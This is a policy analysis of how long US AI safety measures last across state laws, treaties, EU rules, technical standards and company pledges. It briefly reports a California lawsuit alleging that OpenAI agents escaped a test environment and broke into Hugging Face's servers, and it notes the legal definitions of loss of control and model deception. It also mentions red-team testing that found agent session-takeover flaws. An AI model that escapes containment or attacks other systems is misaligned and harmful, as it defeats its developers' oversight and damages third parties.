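States continued to legislate on AI after the order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that by June 2026 state legislators, including some Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than in 2025. Many of the bills were narrower than earlier ones and dealt with subjects such as chatbots that talk to children.

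The Illinois legislature went further than California by passing, almost unanimously, a bill that would require developers of large models to hire an independent auditor to check whether they follow their own safety policies. The bill was awaiting Governor JB Pritzker's decision in mid-June. Republican votes for it suggest that state Republicans don't simply follow the White House on AI.

California used older laws for its most ambitious action so far. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI because its AI agents had escaped a test environment in July and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company.

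The complaint's heading cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance section of its 1872 Civil Code, but not SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53 offers only a fine, while Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

SB 53's definitions may be another reason. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An unsupervised cyberattack counts if it causes more than $1 billion in damage or seriously harms more than 50 people. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it happens outside a test meant to provoke deception and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of agents could therefore break into another company without their developer necessarily having to report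 it.

Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI before suing. The office complains that the company answered with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). OpenAI replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports and that every major AI lab has identified the same problem.

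The court has not yet decided the case, and a nuisance claim over AI testing is novel. But a federal statute that preempted only laws aimed at AI development might still allow this kind of suit. General laws on fraud, negligence and nuisance may be the most durable part of state AI policy, because businesses in every industry are used to them and nobody is campaigning to repeal them.

### When a state needs federal permission

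California's car standards show what happens when a state can act only with a federal agency's consent. Congress preempted state emission standards for new cars in 1967, but let California apply for a waiver because it already had its own standards. EPA must grant the waiver unless it finds one of a few specific faults. Since 1977, other states have been able to copy California's standards.

For decades the agency granted most requests. After California began to regulate greenhouse gases, the agency's decisions changed with the president. The George W. Bush administration refused a waiver in 2008. The Obama administration granted it in 2009 and approved a later set of standards in 2013. The Trump administration withdrew the greenhouse gas part of that approval in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022.

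In December 2024 Biden's EPA granted a waiver for a newer California rule that would have ended sales of most new gasoline cars by 2035. Congress overturned the waiver under the Congressional Review Act, and Trump signed the resolution on 12 June 2025. The Government Accountability Office and the Senate parliamentarian had both concluded that the act didn't cover such waivers, but the Senate's Republican majority voted to overturn it anyway. California and ten other states sued the same day Trump signed. Unless they win, a future administration can't approve a substantially similar waiver without a new statute, so this reversal could be permanent, whereas the 2019 withdrawal lasted two and a half years.

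Carmakers plan new models years ahead, so they suffered too. Ford, Honda, BMW, Volkswagen and Volvo made separate agreements with California during Trump's first term to keep cutting emissions whatever happened to the waiver. They apparently preferred a fixed target to waiting for the next election.

A large part of SB 53's value is that it doesn't need a federal waiver. It would lose that advantage if Congress reached a compromise that preempted state AI laws but let the Commerce Department grant exceptions. The states' power to regulate AI would then depend on who was president, as California's power to regulate car emissions has.

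### Two energy policies that needed no permission

State renewable portfolio standards have done better. These laws require utilities to get a set share of their electricity from sources such as wind and solar. Iowa passed the first in 1983, and Texas followed in 1999 under Governor George W. Bush. Close to thirty states now have one. The standards have continued whether or not the president favored renewable power.

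Opponents challenged Colorado's renewable energy standard in court, arguing that it burdened interstate commerce, but a federal appeals court upheld it in 2015. Judge Neil Gorsuch wrote that opinion and later wrote the Supreme Court's opinion on California's pork law.

State legislators ended the standards that did not last. West Virginia repealed its standard in 2015, and Kansas made its standard voluntary the same year. Ohio cut its target in 2019, and Montana repealed its standard in 2021.

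The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market for power plants in the Northeast, has a similar record. It began in 2009 with ten states, which set a limit on emissions and auction permits to emit. The market was still holding auctions in December 2025, eight months after Trump ordered the attorney general to act against state climate laws. But several members have come and gone:

| State | What happened |
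|---|---|
| New Jersey | Left at the end of 2011 under a Republican governor; returned in 2020 under a Democrat |
| Virginia | Joined in 2021 under a Democrat; left at the end of 2023 under a Republican |
| Pennsylvania | Adopted a rule to join in 2022 under a Democrat; lawsuits kept it out, and in 2025 another Democrat signed a budget that ended the attempt |

Virginia's governor withdrew the state from the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative by regulation, although a statute required it to take part. A state judge ruled in November 2024 that the withdrawal was unlawful, but Virginia stayed out while the case continued. So even at state level, a statute didn't guarantee that the governor would carry out the policy.

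The market survived these departures because the remaining states could run it on their own. A group of states that shared AI auditors or a common incident database could also survive a member leaving, if no single state paid for most of it. California and New York are also less likely than Virginia to change governing party. No Republican has won a race for governor in California since 2006 or in New York between 2002 and 2022. Colorado's AI law shows the risk of relying too heavily on one party's hold on a state.

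### What state law can carry

States are best placed to carry out the parts of a long-term AI plan that involve getting information from companies. They can require safety frameworks, incident reports and audits, and they can protect whistleblowers. Their attorneys general can sue companies that mislead the public. These measures cost little, and a company that has already built a reporting system for one state gains little by dismantling it when a new president takes office.

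State governments can do much less about national security. They lack the classified information needed to test how much a model helps with weapons. SB 53 also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities, so California can do little if the Pentagon uses a model recklessly. Only the federal government can impose export controls, so no state can keep advanced chips out of China.

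The Constitution also forbids states to make treaties, but they can cooperate with foreign governments in looser ways. California linked its carbon market with Quebec's in 2014, so that companies could use permits from either place. Trump's first administration sued, claiming that the arrangement was an unlawful treaty and interfered with foreign policy, but a federal trial court rejected both claims in 2020. California could probably agree with a foreign regulator to use the same form for reporting AI incidents, but it couldn't promise China that American developers would stop training larger models.

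State reporting can also keep a record for a later president. SB 53 lets California officials pass incident reports to the federal government. It also requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years, so a new administration can ask for them even if the previous one had no interest.

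## Treaties, looser international agreements and foreign law

A president, unlike a US state, can offer China limits on American developers, but China has to guess whether the next president will keep to them. The agreement's legal form should affect that guess, but what the United States would lose by leaving probably matters more.

### Ways into an agreement

The Constitution describes only one way for the United States to make an international agreement. The president negotiates a treaty, and two-thirds of the senators present must consent before the president can ratify it.

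Presidents use executive agreements more often than treaties. Simple majorities in both chambers of Congress can approve one, as they did with the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993, though Congress more commonly authorizes a whole class of agreements in advance. For a few subjects, presidents rely on their own constitutional powers, such as command of the armed forces, without a vote in Congress. All these agreements are equally binding under international law.

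Political declarations are not legally binding. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022) argue in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* that such texts increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements. Governments can finish a declaration in time for a summit and do not need a legislature to approve it.

Even a ratified treaty may not bind companies. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* explains that many treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to implement them. A treaty limiting the size of training runs would probably need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and then a statute, before a judge could enforce it against a developer.

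### Ways out

The Constitution does not mention leaving a treaty. In the 19th century presidents and Congress usually ended treaties together, but in the 20th century presidents increasingly acted alone. When Jimmy Carter ended a defense treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). Four justices thought the elected branches should settle the matter, and a fifth thought the suit was premature because Congress had not formally opposed Carter. Nevitt and Patel (2026) point out in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* that no majority ruled on the constitutional question.

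Presidents have ended dozens of treaties on their own, according to *Treaty Exit in the United States*. They include the 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union on missile defenses, which George W. Bush left in 2002. Most scholars think a president may do this if the treaty permits withdrawal and Congress hasn't forbidden it. But the law professor Harold Koh argues in *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* (2018) that presidents have no such general power.

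Congress has begun to resist presidents' withdrawing from treaties on their own. In 2019 it required the president to give it 120 days' notice before leaving the Open Skies treaty, which lets members fly unarmed surveillance planes over one another's territory. Trump withdrew the United States in 2020 without giving that notice. The Justice Department declared the requirement unconstitutional and claimed, apparently for the first time, that Congress can't restrict a president's withdrawal from any treaty. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO unless the Senate consents or Congress passes a law.

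No president has tested the NATO law. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) suggests that judges may be more willing to hear a case in which a president defies a statute than they were in 1979. But a plaintiff must show a personal injury, which members of Congress have usually failed to do. A firm that lost a contract to inspect data centers under an AI treaty might have a better chance of showing one.

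### Do treaties last longer?

*Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko 2019) compared how long treaties and executive agreements stay in force. The sample contains 7,966 agreements from 1982 to 2012 in the State Department's list of treaties in force, only 5 percent of which were treaties. Nyarko counted an agreement as over when it dropped off the list, which happened to 20 percent of the sample. Nyarko used survival analysis, as Thrower did for executive orders, and controlled for the subject, the partner country, the signing president and that president's support in the Senate.

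A typical agreement had an estimated 15 percent chance of ending within the period if it was a treaty and a 50 percent chance if it was an executive agreement. The dataset doesn't show which executive agreements had Congress's approval. To allow for those without it, Nyarko discarded up to a tenth of the executive agreements, starting with the shortest-lived, and still found that treaties lasted longer.

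Nyarko's explanation is that winning over two-thirds of the Senate takes so much effort that presidents do it only for serious promises. If so, the gap between treaties and executive agreements should be wider when the president has little support in the Senate. It was only slightly wider. A treaty's risk of ending in a given year was 73 percent lower than an executive agreement's when support was weak, and 69 percent lower when support was strong. Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary.

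The headline numbers are also less reliable than they look. They are for a "typical" agreement, defined as a defense agreement with Mexico signed under Ronald Reagan, but only 1 percent of defense agreements in the sample were treaties. The model is therefore estimating how long a very rare kind of treaty would last. Treaties dominate only in extradition, where they make up 94 percent of agreements, and governments seldom have a reason to stop returning each other's fugitives.

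Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, makes the more basic objection that Nyarko's method treats an agreement that ends on schedule as a failure. Between 1957 and 1967 the United States made four short agreements to sell surplus crops to Taiwan, adjusting the goods and quantities each time. Each agreement ended, but the cooperation continued. The international coffee agreement of 1962 also had an end date, because countries with growing harvests would not accept fixed export quotas forever. Members renegotiated the quotas three times over the next two decades, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 percent.

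In a random sample of 234 international agreements, Koremenos found that more than half had a planned end. Governments tended to include one when they were unsure how the agreement's benefits would change. AI agreements involve similar uncertainty, since nobody knows which limits will make sense in 2036. Governments could adjust the limits through a series of short agreements, but each renewal would need the US president's support.

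A treaty's survival can depend heavily on when it comes up for renewal. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, was due to expire on 5 February 2021, and Trump had not extended it. Biden took office 16 days before the deadline and extended it in time. If Trump had won the 2020 election, the treaty might well have ended five years earlier than it did.

### The climate agreements

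Treaties on the atmosphere allow a closer comparison, because the United States has dealt with similar problems through agreements of quite different designs.

| Agreement | How the United States joined | US law behind it | Penalty for staying out | US status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate convention (1992) | Senate consent, with no opposition | None that caps emissions | None | Leaves on 27 February 2027 |
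| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Signed, never sent to the Senate | None | None | Never joined |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | The president alone | None of its own | None | Left for the second time in January 2026 |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Senate consent | Clean Air Act | Limits on trade in the chemicals it covers | Member |
| Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol (2016) | Senate consent, 69–27 | A 2020 statute | Limits on trade from 2033 | Member |

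The Kyoto Protocol set emission limits for rich countries and none for developing ones. The Senate had voted 95–0 against any such deal five months before negotiators finished it. Bill Clinton's administration signed it anyway in 1998, and as Carbon Brief's *Q&A* recounts, George W. Bush rejected it. Other governments had designed much of the agreement around American objections, but the United States never joined.

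Barack Obama's negotiators concluded that the next agreement had to avoid the Senate. Under the Paris Agreement, each country writes its own emissions plan and faces no penalty for missing it, which let Obama join in 2016 on his own authority. Trump withdrew the United States, Biden began rejoining on his first day in office, and Trump began withdrawing again on the first day of his second term.

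The Paris Agreement's exit clause kept the United States in for almost all of Trump's first term but only about the first year of his second. A country can't give notice until it has been a member for three years, and the notice then takes a year. The agreement took effect for the United States on 4 November 2016, four days before Trump was first elected, so he couldn't leave until 4 November 2020, the day after he stood for reelection. Biden rejoined early in his term, on 19 February 2021, after the country had been out for only 107 days. The three years had therefore run out by the time Trump returned, and his second notice, recorded in the United Nations' *C.N.71.2025.TREATIES-XXVII.7.d (Depositary Notification)* (2025), took effect exactly a year after he filed it. A lock-in period protects an agreement best if it begins near the end of a president's term, when the president has the least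 time left to negotiate.

But Trump could stop cutting emissions without leaving the Paris Agreement. During his first term, the EPA repealed the Clean Power Plan while the United States was still a member.

Unlike the Paris Agreement, the 1992 climate convention was approved by the Senate, by voice vote, and ratified by a Republican president, George H. W. Bush. The United States remained a party throughout Trump's first term, and his officials kept taking part. On 7 January 2026, Trump ordered the country to withdraw from the convention and more than 60 other agreements and organizations. The United Nations' *C.N.102.2026.TREATIES-XXVII.7 (Depositary Notification)* (2026) records formal notice on 27 February.

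The Senate's consent did little to make the UN climate convention harder to leave, but it may make it easier to rejoin. *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal from the U.N. Framework*, a Just Security article by two legal scholars, argues that the 1992 vote still authorizes a future president to rejoin without asking the Senate again. The convention would take effect for the United States 90 days after the president filed the papers, and the Paris Agreement 30 days after a further filing. If so, a president of either party could use an old Senate vote to rejoin a treaty.

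The United States had also stopped acting as a member well before it gave notice. In 2025 it skipped important meetings and failed to submit its compulsory emissions report. The convention had no way to force the United States to attend or report.

### Why the ozone treaty held

The Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. According to the WTO, it reached universal ratification in 2009 and governments have amended it five times. It has lasted through six changes of party in the White House, and Trump left it off his January 2026 list of international organizations and treaties to leave.

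Under Article 4 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol*, members restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stay out. Once enough countries had joined, a government that refused would have lost suppliers and customers. The economist Scott Barrett has long argued that this kind of enforcement matters more than ambitious targets. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he writes that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance. He told Inside Climate News, for *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, that countries want assurance that others will contribute, and that the Paris Agreement doesn't provide it.

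Companies helped too. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes how chemical firms such as DuPont and ICI shaped governments' positions. A firm with a substitute to sell stands to gain when governments ban the old product everywhere at once.

The latest amendment, agreed in Kigali in 2016, covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolants that replaced the ozone-destroying chemicals but strongly warm the climate. Without it, HFC emissions would almost triple between 2020 and 2050, according to UNEP, the UN's environment agency. In December 2020 Congress passed a law, signed by Trump, to cut HFC production and consumption by 85 percent by 2036. Unusually, Biden took the amendment to the Senate only after this law was in place, and the Senate approved it in September 2022, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Hydrofluorocarbons and the Kigali Amendment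 to the Montreal Protocol*. American firms already had to make the cuts, so joining cost them very little, and they would eventually have lost export markets if the US had stayed out. The US Chamber of Commerce and the main chemical industry lobby backed both the law and the amendment, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Trump administration moves to loosen restrictions it once supported*.

The arrangement has since come under strain. EPA's *Final Rule* (2026), issued in May, relaxed Biden-era deadlines for new cooling equipment, giving supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses five or six more years to stop buying systems that use HFCs. American manufacturers were among the loudest critics. Chemnick (2026) reported in *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda* that one manufacturer told the EPA it had tripled its workforce at a Georgia factory to meet the original dates, and others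 warned that Chinese competitors would now sell older equipment more cheaply.

The manufacturers lost that argument, as the Republican defenders of the clean energy credits had lost theirs a year earlier. But the law's overall limits on HFCs still apply, and Contracting Business' *EPA Announces Rollback of Climate Change Rules, Will Not Affect HFC Phasedown* notes that the EPA has no power to disregard them. An unfriendly administration loosened the details but did not change the treaty or the statute.

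Good drafting explains only part of the Montreal Protocol's success. Only a few companies made the original chemicals, substitutes turned out to be affordable, and most people never noticed the change. Fossil fuels are used throughout the economy, and Kyoto with trade penalties might have collapsed sooner. Barrett himself warns that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy.

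AI resembles the ozone case in that very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a group of countries that controlled those chips could sell them freely to members and refuse everyone else. But unlike the chemical makers in the ozone case, an AI developer told to stop training larger models has no substitute to sell. Inspectors, auditors and makers of chips with built-in monitoring would profit from an AI treaty, but they are small compared with the companies it would restrain.

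### What governments have agreed on AI

International AI agreements look much more like Paris than like Montreal, and most of them bind nobody at all.

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration recognizing that misuse of AI or loss of control over it could cause catastrophic harm. China did not join the governments' statement in Seoul the following May, although a Chinese developer joined the company pledges there. In Paris in February 2025, the United States refused to sign a text that China accepted. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. A year later, in New Delhi, the United States and China both endorsed a vaguer declaration.

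None of these texts required the United States to take any ongoing action, so Trump's refusal in Paris did not break a promise Biden had made.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 members, has produced the only broad AI treaty meant to be legally binding. The Biden administration signed the convention in September 2024, but signing doesn't make a country a party, and Biden left office without ratifying it. Ratification would do little for a plan aimed at frontier models, because the convention focuses on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, exempts national security, and lets each country choose how to deal with private companies.

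The United States and China have also held direct talks. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 policy and company documents from the two countries and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. One of its most useful American sources was Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked before the paper came out, so some of the shared positions it identified were no longer American policy.

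The researchers also point to continuity between Biden and Trump, who both kept talking to China while restricting its access to chips. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the Trump administration announced regular talks with China on AI and a channel for incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

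Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control," according to Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

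Because the agreement is unwritten, neither leader had to defend exact words at home, and officials can start work on the details. But a new president in 2029 would have nothing to revoke, and could truthfully say they didn't know what Trump had promised. Chinese officials couldn't show a breach, because nobody has defined "involved." If a commander approves a list of a thousand targets that an AI system drew up in a minute, both governments could claim that a human was involved.

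Britain wants a more formal agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact." The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI bill.

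That reverses the order that worked for HFCs, where Congress passed the domestic law first. If Trump signed a compact in late 2027, it would have little more than a year to become useful before his successor took office. The clause on incidents has the best chance of lasting, because California already requires developers to report them and New York will from January. An American president would not need a new statute to promise to share those reports, and a successor who stopped sharing them would lose useful warnings.

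### What a partner would give for an American promise

Suppose that the United States and China sign a ten-year agreement to limit training runs in January 2027. It has to survive the elections of 2028 and 2032. If q is the chance that it survives each one, and it never comes back once dropped, China can expect

2 + 4q + 4q²

years of American restraint. The earlier estimates for executive orders put q at 0.71 if a president from the other party is as likely as not to end the policy, and at 0.42 if that president is certain to. China can then expect 6.9 years or 4.4 years.

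Suppose also that China has to make all its concessions at the start, can't take them back, and considers them worth six years of American restraint. Then it should sign only if q is above about 0.62.

Exchanging concessions in stages would help most. If each side makes one every few months and can stop when the other does, China risks losing only its latest concession, and its guess about the 2028 election hardly matters. Koremenos points out that monitoring makes such exchanges possible even when an agreement has no formal punishments, because each side can see whether the other is still complying. Under New START, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear sites up to 18 times a year. The treaty survived Trump's first term, though inspections stopped during the pandemic and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. It expired in February 2026.

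Installments work badly for some parts of an AI deal. A country that pauses for two years while its rival secretly trains a stronger model may never catch up. Inspectors need to find a violation before the violator can benefit from it, and AI progress keeps shortening the time they have.

Notice periods help less. If a new president had to give a year's notice and respected it, the agreement would last 1 − q² years longer on average, or about ten months when q is 0.42. But the climate convention shows how a government can stop cooperating while it is still formally a member. Trump's January 2026 memorandum described withdrawal from UN bodies as ceasing to take part in them or fund them, and did not mention waiting a year. A notice period in an AI treaty would help more if inspectors kept their access until the period ended, since the partner could then use the year to prepare.

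Benefits that a country loses when it leaves an agreement raise q itself. If leaving an AI agreement meant that American companies lost chip sales, or that the intelligence agencies could no longer monitor Chinese data centers, a new president would hear objections from people with influence in either party. This is also the only one of these terms that gives a president who dislikes the agreement a reason to stay in it. Some of the long-lasting restraints proposed in published plans offer members little except safety, which every country gets whether or not it joins.

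The US also has reason to doubt Chinese promises. Xi faces no election, but he can change policy without announcing it, and outsiders would have no court case or Federal Register notice to alert them.

### European law

American companies also have to obey foreign laws, which don't depend on US executive orders. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy.

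The act places heavier duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk," which it presumes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations does. That is a tenth of California's threshold. These developers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains how to meet these duties. Meta refused to sign it but must still show in some other way that it complies with the act.

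The act lets the Commission, the EU's executive body, fine these developers from August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the largest American developers no longer had to report to the federal government under it. Within seven months, they had new obligations under the EU's AI Act. The tests they run to comply with the act also produce information about the models they sell in the United States. A long-term plan could reasonably rely on that information being produced for as long as the EU enforces the act and the companies want European customers.

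Neither is certain. The code of practice came out more than two months late. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw a separate proposal on liability for harm caused by AI. That November it proposed postponing the act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. European companies and governments had asked for relief, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

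American pressure pushed in the same direction. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he thought unfair to American companies. The chip threat is serious because Europe buys its most advanced AI chips from American designers. That December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's digital laws, from entering the United States.

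The November 2025 proposal left the main duties on general-purpose models in place. This is modest evidence that those duties will last, since they are the rules that fall most heavily on American companies and the US government had objected to them. Changing them would require a majority in the European Parliament and the support of most member governments, which is much slower than signing an executive order.

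Enforcement is easier to soften than the act itself, because the Commission alone enforces the rules for these models. In return for lower tariffs, it could open few investigations or settle for small fines without changing the act. A US president can't revoke a European law but can bargain over how strictly the Commission applies it, and a later president who cared about AI safety could bargain for stricter enforcement.

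Companies can also choose whether and when to release products in Europe. Several have delayed products there while they worked out the rules, and a developer could train a dangerous model and use it only inside its American offices. The EU AI Act's main duties begin when a company puts a model on the European market, so European regulators may learn about such a model late or not at all.

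## Technical standards and company commitments

A new president can't revoke a technical standard or a company's promise about its own conduct, because neither needs a government to keep it in force. But new standards are voluntary, and a company can usually drop a promise as easily as a president can drop an executive order. The value of either to a long-term AI plan depends on the consequences for those who ignore it.

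### How a voluntary standard becomes hard to avoid

After a standards body publishes a text, companies can ignore it until someone with power over them starts to refer to it.

Large customers are often the first to require compliance with a technical standard. Since the end of 2017, Defense Department contracts have required suppliers that handle sensitive information to meet a NIST security standard. In 2025, Raytheon and the buyer of its cybersecurity business paid $8.4 million to settle allegations of false claims about compliance.

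Insurers can also insist on a standard. In the 1890s Chicago's fire insurers backed a laboratory to test electrical equipment, and it became Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on many American appliances. Insurers have so far seemed more interested in excluding AI risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding claims about generative AI from general liability policies.

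Judges can use a standard even if no law mentions it. Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable company would have, and a published standard is good evidence of what reasonable care involves. Following common practice isn't always a defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug companies supplied radios at the time.

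Finally, legislators can cite a standard in a statute, either as a duty or as a defense.

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework began with an executive order and outlasted the administration that issued it. Obama ordered the framework in February 2013, NIST published it a year later, and Congress gave it a basis in statute in December 2014. In 2017 Trump required every federal agency to use it. The next year Ohio gave companies a defense against some data breach lawsuits if they followed the framework or one of several alternatives. By the time the White House changed party, many companies had built their security programs around the framework, and neither party had much reason to object to it.

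### NIST's AI framework

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 directed NIST to develop an AI risk management framework, as NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) notes. NIST published the framework nine months before Executive Order 14110, so revoking the order did not affect it.

The framework divides the work into four functions. "Govern" covers a company's policies and who is responsible for them, "map" identifies what could go wrong with a system, "measure" tests for those problems, and "manage" deals with what the tests find. The functions break down into 72 outcomes, none of which limits how dangerous a model may be. A developer could arguably follow the framework closely and still release a model that helps people make pathogens, as long as it had documented the risk and decided to accept it.

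In July 2025, Trump's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST would have to rewrite a category on workforce diversity and parts of the companion guide on generative AI, but almost all the material on testing would stay the same.

NIST has been slow to revise its *AI Risk Management Framework*. In slides for an advisory committee in March 2026, NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework as future work. In June, eleven months after the plan, the framework's web page still described version 1.0 as under revision. Meanwhile, the agency was building on the old text, and in April it outlined a profile for operators of critical infrastructure. The most visible change so far is in vocabulary. In November NIST (2026) released a draft guide to attacks on "SI systems," after Trump's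 order to call AI "Super Intelligence."

Several states have referred to the framework or to standards like it.

| State law | What it does with the standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado (2024) | Companies could show reasonable care by following the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 | Repealed in May 2026, before it took effect |
| Texas (2025) | Companies that find their own violation through an internal review have a defense if they follow NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized framework | In force since January 2026 |
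| Montana (2025) | Operators of critical infrastructure that AI controls must consider NIST or ISO guidance in their risk policies | In force |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | Large developers must explain how their safety frameworks incorporate national and international standards | In force since January 2026 |

Colorado's law would have made NIST's framework matter most, because it covered so many common uses of AI. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains how a company could show reasonable care by using a program consistent with the framework. Legislators removed the requirement for risk programs by votes of 57–6 and 34–1, according to LawFuel, and Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that they also removed the affirmative defenses. Colorado companies therefore lost their main legal reason to follow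 the framework, even though NIST hadn't changed it.

AlgeriaTech's *What TRAIGA Is and Who It Covers* says the Texas clause is arguably the most consequential detail in the law because it makes the NIST framework the "de facto compliance backbone in Texas." That description seems too strong, since a company can choose another recognized framework.

The Texas and Montana laws also refer to the latest version of NIST's text. That keeps them up to date without another vote, but it lets a president change what they reward by telling NIST to edit the text. If a future administration cut the generative AI profile to two pages, a Texas company could claim the defense by following those two pages. Citing a fixed edition would prevent this, but the edition would soon be out of date.

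### ISO/IEC 42001 and the evidence on behavior

ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organizations should manage their AI work, is further from the president's reach. Two international standards bodies based in Geneva published it in December 2023. The American member of ISO, the larger of the two, is a private nonprofit, so a president can't withdraw the country from ISO as Trump did from the climate convention. The standard covers who is responsible for AI work, how the organization assesses risks and how it checks itself. An outside auditor can certify that a company meets the standard, usually for three years with yearly checks. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025.

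Like NIST's framework, the standard governs a company's procedures and sets no limit on what its models may be able to do.

Researchers have not yet shown that either document changed a frontier developer's decision to train or release a model. Developers cite such standards in their safety policies, but a company may cite one because it already does what the standard recommends.

There is better evidence that outside testing changes what developers do. According to NIST, the federal testing center, CAISI, has agreements with frontier developers that waive their terms of service so that its staff can try to break the models' safeguards. In 2025 its testers found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI reported fixing them within one business day. However, fixing a bug costs a company much less than holding back a model.

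Environmental standards have a longer record. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, a program the American chemical industry started after the Bhopal disaster. At the time, the program had no outside audits or real penalties, and its members improved their environmental performance more slowly than comparable firms that had not joined. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, found that American factories certified under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard with outside audits, complied better with air pollution law than similar uncertified factories. Audits may explain the difference, though the two programs differed in other ways and careful companies may be more likely to seek certification.

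### Pledges and safety frameworks

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises at Biden's White House. These included having internal and external testers attack their models before release, protecting unreleased model weights from theft, and reporting publicly on what new models could do. Nine more companies joined over the next year. The promises were to last until regulations covered the same issues, so they did not formally end when Trump took office.

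*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight promises. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. The scores reflect disclosure as much as conduct, so a company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would also have scored zero.

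At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework would define the level at which a severe risk became intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted 12 published frameworks in March 2025.

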